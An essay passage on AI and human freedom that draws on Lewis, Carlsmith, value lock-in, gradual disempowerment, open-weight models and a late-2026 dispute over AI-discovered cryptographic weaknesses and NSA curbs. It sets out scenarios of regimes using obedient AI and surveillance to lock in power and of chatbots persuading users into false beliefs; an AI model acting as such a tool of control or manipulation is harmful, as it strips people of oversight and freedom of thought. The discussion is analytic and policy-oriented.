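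Parents and teachers had always tried to shape the young, but Lewis thought they had once been bound by the morality they taught. He called this morality the Tao, and believed it was objective and had been recognized by all the great cultures. A Roman father who believed it was noble to die for Rome was passing on something he held to be true. If he did not believe it but found it useful for his son to believe it, he was treating the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chicks.

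This directly challenges the view that the loss made people freer. Spinoza hoped that people who no longer feared omens would be harder to rule. Lewis thought that if rulers and subjects stopped believing in any common law above them, the subjects would have nothing left to appeal to.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this argument in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He takes the conditioners seriously because he finds it plausible that AI will put some people now alive in their position. Even if everyone on Earth voted on the values of the future, they would be a tiny minority compared with the people who came later. But he objects that Lewis never says what people should do if there is no Tao. A tyrant who wrongly believed in the Tao would still be a tyrant, and the frightening consequences of its absence don't show that it exists.

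Carlsmith also thinks Lewis misunderstands freedom. Suppose Joe can create either Alice, who would love only paperclips, or Bob, who would love joy, and will give a powerful machine to whichever he creates. He creates Bob because he knows Bob will use the machine to make people happy. Carlsmith says this doesn't make Bob a slave, because Bob thinks about what to do and acts on what he cares about, as everyone does. All values have causes, and Bob is no less free because one of the causes was a person. It would be quite different if Alice already existed and Joe broke into her house at night and altered her brain until she loved joy, because she would have objected.

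This answers the claim that anyone whose values were chosen by others is a slave, but it doesn't remove the political worry. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Each copy would be as free as Bob, but none would ever vote the dictator out. Religious dissenters in the seventeenth century won the freedom to disagree with those in power, but that freedom is worth little in a society where nobody is disposed to use it.

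But believing in an objective morality has never been enough to prevent tyranny. The judges who convicted Galileo believed in one. Carlsmith argues that people can insist on consent, and can tell an argument from an operation on someone's brain, whether or not they believe in an objective morality. He doesn't want to leave future values to chance either, because unguided nature produced the parasitic wasps that troubled Darwin. He wants people to become far wiser before they make any irreversible choice about the long-term future, and to make it through a fair and legitimate process.

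### Freedoms that nobody could win back

Such a choice would be value lock-in, which means fixing one set of values for a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways AI might make this possible. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them. An army of machines trained to obey would not desert, and a regime could use AI to watch everyone and find dissenters before they organized. Scriptures and constitutions have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy them exactly. With AI, a regime could also copy its loyal supporters.

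The Copernican ban failed because the Pope had no power over printers in Leiden, the censors of 1616 died, and Settele could appeal to superiors who disagreed with Anfossi. If every censor had been a copy of Anfossi, and no country had been beyond his reach, the ban might still be in force, even if the evidence for the Earth's motion were as good as it is now.

Lock-in on this scale would require one group to gain control and keep its machines loyal. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not say how likely that is, but they argue that countries should agree on limits before knowing who will lead in AI. A government might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but a government that had already won would have no reason to share. The Polish nobles of 1573 similarly secured their religious peace while the throne was empty, and made the next king swear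 to respect it.

### People whom nobody needs

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence without a coup or a dictator. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* summarizes the argument, people would hand over tasks one by one to AI systems that do them better. A company that kept its human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a government might hand over its planning for similar reasons. Each step could be voluntary and sensible. Eventually, economies, governments and cultures would no longer need human participation, and people would find it hard to influence them.

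The history of toleration gives the argument some support. When Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, Frederick William of Brandenburg invited French Protestants to settle in his lands, and about 20,000 came. He shared their Calvinist faith, but he also wanted their skills, because the Thirty Years' War had emptied much of his territory. If machines could have woven his cloth and fought his battles, he would have had one less reason to invite them.

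But people have also kept rights when nobody needed their work. Pensioners still have the vote, and politicians in many countries are afraid to offend them. This is a good reason to doubt that people who lose their economic value must also lose their political power. It isn't conclusive, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and who could strike or refuse to pay taxes if a government abolished elections. In Bostrom's utopia nobody needs human effort, so people would have to keep their power without this kind of leverage, which no country has tried.

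### The case for wide access

These dangers would be smaller if many people had powerful AI of their own. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* leaves open whether the best systems will serve only a few company and political leaders or almost everyone. Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models without asking permission. The best of these models are only some months behind the best closed models available to the public.

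Such models keep AI available to the public, much as the Leiden printers kept Galileo's work available to his readers. A government may control every AI company on its territory and still be unable to recall a file that people have downloaded. But a lead of a few months may come to matter more than it does now. If a century of progress took a decade, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years at today's pace. Companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and an owner of a million chips can run far more copies than a student with a laptop.

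AI could also help people reflect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. A girl in a strict household can ask a chatbot questions she wouldn't dare ask her father, and it won't lose patience with her. She gains some freedom of thought immediately, without any change in the law.

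How much a girl gains from a chatbot depends on who trained it. A chatbot that can talk people out of a false belief can presumably talk them into one, and its owner may not want her to ask certain questions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to favour honest models because users prefer them, though some users may prefer flattery. But a girl who can compare answers from several companies' models is better off than one whose school, employer and government all use the same model.

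### Weaknesses in cryptography

A dispute that began in December 2026 shows how quickly a question about AI can become one about freedom of inquiry. Earlier that year, companies had openly published cryptographic weaknesses found with AI. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed digital signature system and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks did not affect any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at testing ciphers, because the world was about to switch to new "post-quantum" ciphers, designed to withstand quantum computers.

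The later findings did concern systems in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, called for a faster switch and cited private disclosures from AI companies. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and that an American official felt it necessary to say that people didn't need to hoard food.

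On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

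The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, who had published her view the day before. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about when they disclose a weakness, but distinguishes this from slowing the research. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and she sees no way to confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but this doesn't weaken most of her argument.

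The companies say that the weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics. Galileo's argument that a ban is futile therefore applies to them, as it did to the phases of Venus. But readers needed no protection from Copernicus, while these weaknesses could be used to read a hospital's records, so keeping them secret while people repair their systems protects those people.

The US government may want more than careful disclosure. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it asked the companies to pause this work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, and adds that the NSA might demand a first look at findings. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* lists security clearances for sensitive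 research and limits on what commercial users can do as other possible rules. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports objections from large technology companies and independent experts, who say such controls would harm national security.

Requiring clearances would change who may work on the question, because many of the best cryptographers are not American citizens and few of those could get a clearance. VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes delays them, which he likens to a secret regulatory regime. He thinks the officials are acting sensibly, and they may be. But researchers can't easily challenge a restriction they don't know exists. The Church published its decree of 1616, so printers at least knew what it had forbidden.

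The NSA's earlier attempt to restrict encryption research failed. Two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976. The following year an NSA employee warned that presenting such work at conferences might break the export laws, but academics continued to publish. The US government lifted most of its export controls on strong encryption in 2000, after a delay of 24 years. That was far shorter than Rome's delay, and the researchers had universities, companies and courts on their side. Today the AI companies that would have to resist government restrictions own the models and depend on the government's goodwill.

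### What would show freedoms spreading or narrowing

The cryptography dispute is an early test. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new ciphers by the first half of 2027. Other organizations will need longer, but once most of them have switched, the companies will have little reason to keep the findings secret. If they publish their methods then, they will only have delayed disclosure, but freedom of inquiry will have narrowed if the methods stay secret and outsiders still need a clearance to study the subject. Researchers whom the NSA turns away should also be able to learn why and appeal to someone else, as Settele did.

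The lag of open models is worth following for the same reason, but the gap between what the public can use and what companies and governments keep for themselves is more important. Outsiders can't measure that gap unless someone with access to the unreleased models reports on them. If it grew from a few months to a few years, that would be a bad sign, even if the public models kept improving.

Researchers could test whether AI helps people think for themselves by randomly assigning several thousand volunteers to assistants from different companies and asking the volunteers about politics and religion over several years. If the users of each assistant gradually came to agree with one another and with the company that made it, the assistants would be narrowing their opinions. If people changed their minds in many directions and could explain why, that would be evidence that the assistants were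 helping them think for themselves.

Gradual disempowerment should affect public finances before it changes constitutions. Most rich countries now get a large part of their revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If that part shrank because machines had replaced workers, researchers could check whether governments that no longer relied on these taxes were more likely to postpone elections or ignore protests. They could also count how many human soldiers and officials would have to cooperate for an illegal order to take effect. That number is now large in most countries, and any of those people can refuse.
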